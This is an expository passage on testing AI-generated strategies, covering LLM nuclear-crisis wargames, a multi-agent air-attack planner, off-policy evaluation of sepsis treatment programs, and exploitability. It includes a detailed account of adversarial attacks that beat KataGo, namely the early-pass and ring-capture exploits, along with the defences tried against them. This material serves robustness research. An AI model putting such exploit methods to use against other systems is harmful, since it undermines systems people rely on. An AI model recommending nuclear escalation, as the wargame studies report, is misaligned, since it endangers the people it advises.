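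A team writing later in War on the Rocks found much less escalation. They gave two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, a long-standing border dispute and let the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. The team then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear use occurred only in the third version, which gave Red an explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

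This suggests that the objective drives escalation more than the weapons or the models do, but the evidence is weak. The team ran each version only a few times. Even if a version led to nuclear use 63 percent of the time, three runs would all end without it about one time in twenty. Unlike Payne's players, the team's had no set goals and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu, and the team says it does not know which change mattered. A referee must also decide what each free-form move achieves, which adds another source of variation.

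More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but they would not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. The team compares this to repeatedly weighing a steak with a butcher's thumb on the scale. To find the bias, researchers have to vary the model and the setting, and compare the results with something outside the model.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, did this on a much larger scale, but asked for single decisions instead of playing out games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and varied which country the model was advising and how the text described the danger. They asked each version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. All five answers were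 the same for only 43 percent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

These rates may be so far below Payne's 95 percent largely because the two studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers. Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players deciding each turn. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of such games would include it. Differences in rules, prompts and models could account for the rest of the gap.

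Details that should not matter can also change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), language models play a repeated game in which each can cooperate or betray the other. Changing the format of a player's description, or the wording of the instructions, changed how much the players cooperated, although the pay-offs stayed the same. Changing how the prompt presented past moves had little effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. It fixes the first nine rounds of a crisis and asks models for the tenth move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in this study recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

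### Generating and testing plans in a loop

Some systems connect a generator directly to a simulator, as *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does for air attacks on a defended target. One AI agent proposes routes, a second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third turns the best options into timed actions for bombers and fighters. A program checks the actions against fixed rules and sends violations back for repair. The finished plan runs unchanged in a simulator, where an AI opponent predicts the aircraft's movements and shifts its defences. The system scores the plan on success, losses and how far the aircraft strayed from their planned paths. People can use the scores to pick a plan or improve the generator.

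Against an opponent that made no predictions, the full planning system succeeded in 86 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for a single model planning in one step. It also lost 42 percent fewer aircraft. In a separate test against the predicting opponent, it succeeded in 61 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent for the next best generator.

All of these results come from the researchers' own two-dimensional simulator, which also supplied the training data for the predicting opponent. They show that the loop finds plans that do better inside the simulator, but they are not evidence that the plans would work in a real attack. The paper also counts it as an advantage that the predicting opponent defeats more plans than a rule-based one does. The predicting opponent is therefore a stricter test, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because it may defeat plans that a real enemy would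 not.

Huang and colleagues also compared how the simulator, human experts and a language model that only read the plans ranked seven plans. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped, while the language model's differed more. The experts could therefore predict the simulator's ranking, but no one has tested whether the experts or the simulator could predict a real battle.

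The most useful result for a checker comes from testing seven plans against three versions of the opponent: one without a prediction model, one with ordinary training, and one whose training gave extra weight to bombers.

| Plan | No prediction | Ordinary training | Extra weight on bombers | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
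| 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

A different plan ranks first against each of the three opponents: Plan 3, Plan 1 and Plan 7. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys misled the opponent that had ordinary training, so Plan 1's 90 percent may come from a weakness that a real enemy would not have. Plan 7 never falls below 73 percent and is never more than 10 points behind the best plan, whereas Plan 3 falls 40 points behind when the opponent changes.

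Even this comparison may be unreliable. Every figure in the bomber-weighted column is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests few runs. If each plan was run 15 times, Plan 7 succeeded 11 times and Plan 1 succeeded 8 times, and chance could easily produce that difference.

### Testing across assumptions

The same comparison works for any strategy whose simulator rests on uncertain assumptions. The checker adds the simulator's assumptions to those already listed with the plan and marks the ones that no measurement supports. In a wargame, these would include the opponent's aims, what the opponent knows, how victory is scored and which AI model plays each side. Someone who did not write the plan should preferably set a range of plausible values for each, because the plan's author may choose a range in which the plan works.

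The checker then changes one assumption at a time to find out which ones matter. Next, the checker changes the important ones together, since two changes that are harmless separately can be disastrous together. Five assumptions with three values each give 243 versions of the simulator, and 20 runs of each version make 4,860 runs per plan. Using the same chance events for every plan makes differences between the plans easier to see.

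The report should give the point at which the ranking of the plans reverses, because an average can hide it. Suppose the clinic can see 40 patients a day, and it scores one point for each patient it sees and loses two for each it turns away. If reminders reduce missed appointments to 10 percent, booking 44 patients earns 39.6 points and booking 50 earns 30. If reminders do nothing and 20 percent of patients still miss their appointments, booking 44 earns 35.2 points and booking 50 earns 40. The ranking reverses when one patient in six misses an appointment. The clinic therefore only needs to know whether reminders bring the rate below one in six, which it can learn by sending reminders before it changes any bookings.

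When nobody can settle such a question in advance, a strategy that does fairly well in every plausible version is usually safer than one that does best in the version its author expected. The checker can compare each plan's lowest result across the versions, or its largest shortfall against the best alternative. Plan 7 in the table does best on both measures. Relying on either measure can lead to an overly cautious choice, because the result may depend on a single far-fetched version, so someone has to justify including each extreme.

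A bad strategy will pass if every version of the simulator leaves out the same mechanism, as both smart-home simulators did. Only real outcomes can expose the omission. The checker can run the simulator on past cases that were not used to build it, and count how many of the strategies it approved had failed in reality. If 20 approved strategies all succeeded, the true failure rate among approved strategies could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 successes and no failures. These estimates apply to a new strategy only if the past cases resemble it.

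A clinic or a delivery company might collect that many. For nuclear crises there are almost no outcomes to compare, and Panda and Reddie point out that there has never been a nuclear war between states. In such cases, planners should not read a strategy's success rate in the simulator as a probability. The simulated failures are still useful, because each one is a specific sequence of events that planners can examine. If the sequence seems plausible, they can change the plan.

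## Estimating a strategy's value from past records

Hospitals, companies and public agencies keep records of what they did and how it turned out. Where a new strategy would have made the same choices as the people in those records, the outcomes are evidence about it, and the checker needs no simulator. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new strategy would do from records that people made while following a different one. ("Policy" is the word for a rule for choosing actions in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions.)

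### Weighting past cases

Suppose the clinic has sent reminders to a randomly chosen fifth of its 1,000 patients. Of the 200 who got a reminder, 180 came, and of the other 800, 640 came. The clinic wants to know how many would come if it reminded a random half. A patient's chance of getting a reminder would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so each reminded patient counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The chance of not getting one would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so each of the others counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted number who came is 2.5 × 180 + 0.625 × 640 = 850, or 85 percent. This is halfway between the 90 percent who came with a reminder and the 80 percent who came without one, as expected when half the patients are reminded.

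A strategy with several steps needs one such ratio for each step, and the checker multiplies them to get the weight of the whole record. The estimate is the average outcome after weighting:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the recorded situation in case $i$ at step $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is the action people took, $r_i$ is the final outcome, and each $\pi$ gives the probability of that action under the new or the old strategy. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which adds some bias but usually makes the estimate much steadier.

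The clinic knows its old probabilities because it chose patients at random. Doctors don't record how likely they were to choose another dose, so researchers have to estimate $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the same records. Any error in that estimate affects every weight.

### Effective sample size

A thousand records can contain very little information about a new strategy if a few of them hold most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that the weighted set is worth:

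$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the full number of records if all the weights are equal, and is about 1 if one record holds nearly all the weight. For the plan to remind half the patients, it is 640. For a plan to remind everyone, it is 200, because only the 200 patients who were reminded match that plan.

Longer strategies are much harder to evaluate from past records. Suppose a fixed strategy, which always chooses the same action in the same situation, has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with past practice at each of 10 steps. It will match a whole record with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so 500 records will contain about 0.5 matches on average, and about 61 percent of the time they will contain none. One match hardly helps, because its weight is 1,024. If that patient survived, the basic formula puts the survival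 rate at 1,024/500, or 205 percent. The variant that divides by the sum of the weights gives 100 percent if the patient survived and 0 if not. With 90 percent agreement at each step, about 174 of the 500 records would match.

The number of matching records also collapses in real medical data. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a program to recommend treatments for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the program recommended. Even a fixed strategy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167. Patients who matched the program's strategy also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13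 for all patients, because a shorter record contains fewer decisions that could differ from the program's.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about this method also concerns sepsis. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the AI Clinician, a program that recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The researchers trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states, and gave each treatment five dose levels, for 25 possible actions. They scored survival as plus 100 points and death as minus 100. From the records, they estimated how often each action led from one state to another, then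 calculated which action in each state gave the best expected result.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In the test records, it would have had patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time, instead of 17 percent. The researchers scored it by weighted importance sampling, after softening it to take its recommended action 99 percent of the time and one of the other 24 actions otherwise. This gave every record some weight, but one disagreement still cut a record's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, other things being equal. The researchers built 500 versions, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,000 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The median estimate was 84.5 points for the AI and 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring a small discount on later outcomes, those scores correspond to death rates of about 8 percent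 for the AI and 22 percent for the doctors.

They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given about the dose the AI recommended. This is weak support for the AI's recommendations, because Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, found a similar pattern for their own program, for random doses and for no treatment. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so death rates are higher among patients whose doses were far from almost any low recommendation.

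Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a result in the original paper that should have been a warning. In most of the 500 versions, a strategy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring was lenient on hard cases. Some patients die despite good care, and their deaths count against the doctors. But if the AI would have treated those patients differently, their records get almost no weight, so their deaths barely affect its score.

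They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single step. The record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug, and the program may learn to give it to such patients. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the program, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It went hours without recommending any treatment for a patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low.

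Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on a narrower group of patients, and that one patient is weak evidence. That patient's own doctors had also tolerated the low pressure for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in the drug. The no-drug strategy's score came only from patients who had received no drugs, the healthiest group. Komorowski and colleagues argued that if the same bias had driven the AI Clinician's score, the program would have recommended no treatment for most patients, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also excluded rare actions, and in 513 of the 750 states doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and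 stressed that the program was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

The reply deals well with the rebuilt version, but it doesn't show that the score is reliable. Its explanation of the no-drug result describes how this method can pass a strategy that would kill people. The score of a strategy that gives more drugs can also come from an unrepresentative group of patients, though a different group. The 5 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks because it applies to single steps. If doctors take the recommended action 5 percent of the time at each of three steps, only one record in 8,000 will match all three.

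The no-drug result did not depend on the critics' choices either. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) evaluated a replica of the AI Clinician with several models of how doctors behave. Both the replica and the no-drug strategy appeared to beat the doctors, the no-drug strategy by a wider margin.

### How never treating anyone can score well

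Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and 200 have severe sepsis. Five percent of mild cases die whether or not they get drugs, while severe cases die 40 percent of the time with drugs and 80 percent without. Doctors treat every severe case and half of the mild ones, and 12 percent of all patients die. If nobody got drugs, 20 percent would die. But the only records that match the no-drug strategy come from the 400 untreated mild cases, so weighted importance sampling gives an estimate of 5 percent.

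A large effective sample size doesn't show that an estimate is sound. In this example it is 400, but the estimate leaves out the severe cases. The average weight gives a better warning, because it should be about 1 when the records cover everything a strategy would do. Here each matching record has a weight of 2 and the rest have 0, and the average is only 0.8 because the severe cases have dropped out of the calculation.

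*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes the same problem in sepsis records. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the estimate for a strategy that always withholds it gives those patients' records almost no weight and leaves out most of the deaths.

Before scoring a new strategy, the checker can test the scoring method on a strategy known to be bad, such as never treating patients or choosing treatments at random. If the bad strategy scores well, a good score for the new one means little. The checker should also look at which records count most toward the new strategy's score, and whether those patients resemble the ones the strategy is meant for.

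### Language-model policies in 2026

Later methods try to compensate for scarce matches by adding a model that predicts outcomes, much like the learned simulators already described. A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on real cases. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

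where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the predicted outcome of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average prediction for the actions that the new strategy would choose. With enough data, the estimate comes out right if either the predictions or the weights are right. With few effective records, the correction depends on the luck of a few patients.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) shows that this problem is far from solved. The study trained a small language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Its system, R-LLMC, draws eight suggestions from the model and takes the one a separate program rates best, favoring suggestions on which that program's two estimates agree. The study tested R-LLMC on the records of 500 other patients, using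 a scale from −1 (certain death) to 1 (certain survival).

| Strategy | Effective sample size, of 500 | Doubly robust estimate | Outcome model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as estimated from the records | 500 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Language model without this training | 2.1 | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Numerical model trained to imitate doctors | 2.46 | −0.481 | 0.583 |
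| R-LLMC | 1.9 | 0.881 | 0.685 |

R-LLMC appears to beat the doctors by 0.214, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the estimate's effective sample size is about two patients, and one patient accounts for two-thirds of the total weight. At 47 percent of the steps, the ratio of probabilities was so extreme that the researchers capped it at a factor of 20. The narrow interval is therefore weak evidence that R-LLMC is better, particularly since it leaves out the uncertainty from training the models.

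The other rows give good reason to distrust the estimates. Random treatment has an estimated score below −1, which is impossible. The model that only imitates doctors should score about as well as they do, yet its doubly robust estimate is more than a point lower than their score. Small differences from the doctors' estimated behaviour multiply over a long stay until almost no records count towards the estimate. Pei and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say the estimates don't show a change in mortality and the system would need a prospective test before any clinical use.

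*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an AI strategy for dosing a sedative, but the effective sample size was only 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. Its two evaluation methods disagreed about whether the AI or the doctors did better. An outcome model estimated a value of 0.390 for the AI and −0.051 for the doctors. Importance sampling estimated −0.475 for the AI, with an interval from −3.197 to 1.222, and 0.283 for the doctors. Lee and colleagues concluded that the effective sample was too small to evaluate the AI with reasonable certainty.

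Their figures can also be used to check the outcome model. When the strategy under test is the doctors' own, every weight is 1, so importance sampling gives the average of the observed outcomes. That average was 0.283, but the outcome model estimated −0.051. The model was off by about 0.33 on the one strategy whose result was already known, which is a large error compared with the 0.44 advantage it predicted for the AI.

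Agreement between methods is more encouraging than disagreement, but the methods can share a mistake. For example, Pei and colleagues' doubly robust estimate uses the same outcome model as the estimate reported alongside it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement as a diagnostic, because agreement doesn't remove the methods' shared assumptions.

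### Causes missing from the records

All of these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors often act on things that nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but doctors can see that half of them are sicker. The doctors treat 80 percent of the sicker patients and 20 percent of the others.

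| | Died with treatment | Died without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Other patients | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Treatment helps both groups, and 22.5 percent of patients would die if doctors treated everyone, compared with 30 percent if they treated no one. But a checker who sees only the bottom row will conclude that treatment nearly doubles the death rate. This time the weights don't reveal the error, since they average exactly 1 and the effective sample size for either strategy is 500. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

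No calculation on the records can show that they include every important factor, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians. Even recorded factors can get lost when researchers compress a patient's history. In one test, Gottesman's team sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a program on the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting programs agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

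*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, had both problems. Its importance-sampling estimate had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, far below the 10 percent that the study cites as a common minimum, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. Two other estimates of the AI's improvement differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding (the effect of shared causes like those in the example), the gap shrank to 0.007.

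### Staying close to past practice

The usual remedy is to consider only strategies that resemble what people have already done. Gottesman and colleagues advise limiting a program to actions that doctors have taken often enough in similar cases. They also suggest letting it recommend several treatments with different probabilities, so that more records match. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* made recommendations only where doctors had treated similar patients in several ways. Its strategies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice, and still had higher estimated values.

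Collecting more records is a less dependable remedy. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* points out that the additional patients may not have received the treatments the strategy recommends, in which case the effective sample size may not grow.

Heavy selection also makes a strategy differ more from what is in the records. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, in which a language model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and keeps the one with the highest score. With one answer per problem, the effective sample size was 3,973, the full number of test problems. It fell to about 25 with the best of 256 answers and about 10 with the best of 512.

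Pei and colleagues tried a direct form of the remedy on 571 patients at a second hospital. They blended each strategy with the doctors' estimated behaviour until, in a validation sample, the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients and no patient held more than a tenth of the total weight. R-LLMC's estimated advantage was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it may have had no advantage. The blending may not explain the whole drop, because the hospitals differed and the system chose only vasopressor doses at the second one. The estimate is also for the blended strategy, so a hospital that adopted the original could get a different result.

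This remedy rules out assessing the most novel strategies. Records can help identify the best of the decisions doctors already make, but they can't show how well a treatment works if nobody has given it. If a strategy takes an action nobody has tried, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the weight is undefined, which leaves only an outcome model's extrapolation. In war and public policy, even recorded cases that match the strategy may mislead, because an opponent who notices the new strategy may stop behaving as the records suggest.

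The clinic's records have the same gap, since they include no day with more than 42 bookings. The clinic could take 44 bookings on a few randomly chosen days to get its first records of a strategy slightly beyond its current practice.

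## Searching for an opponent's best reply

Simulator runs and past records test a strategy against behaviour that someone has already imagined or seen, but a real opponent can study the strategy and choose a reply to it. In the stick game, taking one stick each turn usually beat random play but always lost to an opponent who knew the right reply. A checker therefore has to search for the most damaging reply.

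### Win rates and exploitability

Suppose a generator proposes a rock-paper-scissors strategy that plays rock 50 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 percent each. The loser of each round pays the winner one point. Against someone who always plays scissors, the strategy wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 points per round. A thousand past rounds against that player would show a profit of about 250 points. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, so it loses an average of 0.25 points per round.

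Always playing paper is the best reply, meaning the opponent's strategy that leaves this one with the lowest average result. If $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of strategy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $v^*$ is the result that optimal play guarantees, then

$$b(\pi)=\arg\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma),\qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-v\big(\pi,b(\pi)\big)$$

Playing each move a third of the time breaks even against any opponent, so $v^*$ is 0 and the exploitability is $0-(-0.25)=0.25$. The definition assumes two players, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. If the players have different roles, such as moving first or second, researchers usually average exploitability over both roles.

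A match against an excellent opponent can leave most of a weakness undetected. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program to play Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate the best reply exactly. A nearly optimal player beat the program by 0.72 points per game, only 30 percent of the roughly 2.39 that the best reply would have won, because its strategy was designed to be hard to beat. The trained program was also slightly more exploitable than a player who chose moves at random.

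A program's reputation can also overstate how well it plays. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how Romein and Bal checked two leading programs for the board game Awari against a database of perfect play. The programs chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases, although people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

A feature that looks like an improvement can increase exploitability. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write game-playing programs and measured their exploitability in small games. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from earlier moves raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The researchers attribute this to the opponent's ability to corrupt the guesses with misleading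 moves.

Keeping a strategy close to expert play makes it easier to evaluate from past records, but doesn't reliably protect it from exploitation either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that a small copying error generally limits how far the results can fall below the experts' own, but that no comparable limit on exploitability holds for every game. In some games, a slight departure from expert play allows a very different and much more damaging reply.

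### Training an attacker

To calculate the best reply exactly, a program has to account for every situation the game can reach. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version has about $10^{160}$, too many for any computer to go through.

Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker. They freeze the strategy, so finding the best reply becomes an ordinary search for the actions that earn the most reward. The attacker plays many games against the frozen strategy and looks ahead before each move, using the strategy's own move probabilities to predict its replies. In a card game, the attacker also samples hands the strategy might hold, favoring those that fit how it has played. The attacker then learns from the results and plays again.

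The product is an approximate best reply, $\hat\sigma$. The true best reply does at least as much damage, so

$$v^*-v(\pi,\hat\sigma)\le\text{Exploitability}(\pi)$$

A successful attack proves that the strategy has a weakness at least as large as the one measured, apart from sampling error. The strategy may still have a weakness if the attack fails, because this attacker may have missed it.

A trained attacker can miss much of the possible gain even against a simple strategy. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs on poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69 percent of the possible gain, while an older poker method found 99 percent. Against random play, the trained attacker found 98.9 percent and the older poker method found 64.6 percent. The older method did well against the first player because it assumes that the opponent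 will keep calling.

An attacker can also fail because it never wins a game and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues think this happened in chess, where the same method beat an early version of a program but none of the versions trained for at least twice as long. But the finished program was far from unbeatable, since even with search it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

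Using several kinds of attacker reduces this risk. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three replies from different starting points with three different methods, keeps the most successful, and reports that reply's gain as a lower bound. Measuring that gain again in new games is safest, because the best of three noisy scores tends to be slightly too high.

This search can take more computation than creating the strategy did. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) reports that, in the sequential games it tested, training a strategy took less than four hours per run, but estimating its exploitability took up to 12 hours. A checker with a small fraction of the generator's computation may therefore stop long before it finds a serious weakness.

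### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known attacks of this kind were on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches for each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

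In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The attackers started with random networks and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo. They learned only from their own moves, because imitating KataGo would not have helped them beat it.

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

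Another attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a different weakness. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

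The attackers were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs, so their wins came from specific weaknesses in KataGo. Training the second attacker took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Thousands of ordinary games would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because a normal opponent has no reason to play the way the attackers did. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before, although Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

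The attack also worked on programs the attacker had not trained against, but much less often, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. People could adapt it better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, the project's collection of these matches, Pelrine beat Leela Zero in six of nine games and exploited a leading KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15. Pelrine also won after giving the KataGo-based bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

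### Three defences and later results

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version searching 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of 400 games against that version when it searched 4,096 visits per move.

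Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's training on hand-made positions, which had continued for longer by then. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training each new defender partly against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The researchers suspected that the older design had trouble recognising large rings.

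| Defence | Attack that the defender had not trained against | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
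| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table used some form of ring. A person would find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a defence against one often failed against the next.

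The defences made attacks harder. The new ring attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games, but it won only 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. But training the final attacker from the ninth round took only 26 percent as much computing as training the defender, and that attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The need to find attacks also limited the defence, because the attack half of the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing as the defence half.

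Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the underlying cause. A program that trains against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so training does little to push either copy into positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that combines the two designs. On 24 games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's measured chance of success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. Those games came from an attacker trained against a different program, so the result is weak evidence of how the new network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's own defence, for example, had stopped the original attack but then failed against a retrained one.

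KataGo has since adopted transformers. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better average play doesn't show that the ring weakness is gone, since older versions were already far stronger than any person when they lost to attacks that exploited it.

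In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start after studying the program for months. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success. Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting. Three games are too few to measure their difference in strength, and Shin said that consistent wins with that handicap were not assured. But the match suggests that long study of a particular opponent can help even without a trick like the ring attack.

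### Conflicts and markets

It should be unusually easy to build a Go strategy that nobody can exploit, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. That seems likely, although real attackers often cannot practice against a frozen copy of the plan, as Wang's team could. But if a government uses a publicly available AI system to write its strategy, an opponent may be able to ask the same system what it would propose.

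The formula for exploitability also requires known pay-offs, which are rare in real conflicts. Suppose a company plans to enter a market with low prices. If the established rival ignores the newcomer, the company will earn $10 million and the rival $3 million. If the rival matches the prices, the company will earn $4 million and the rival $5 million. If the rival sells below cost, the company will lose $6 million and the rival $8 million. A rival that wants the most profit this year will match the prices, but one that wants to drive the newcomer out may accept the loss. The plan therefore earns $4 million or loses $6 million, depending on the rival's aim, which it may never have stated.

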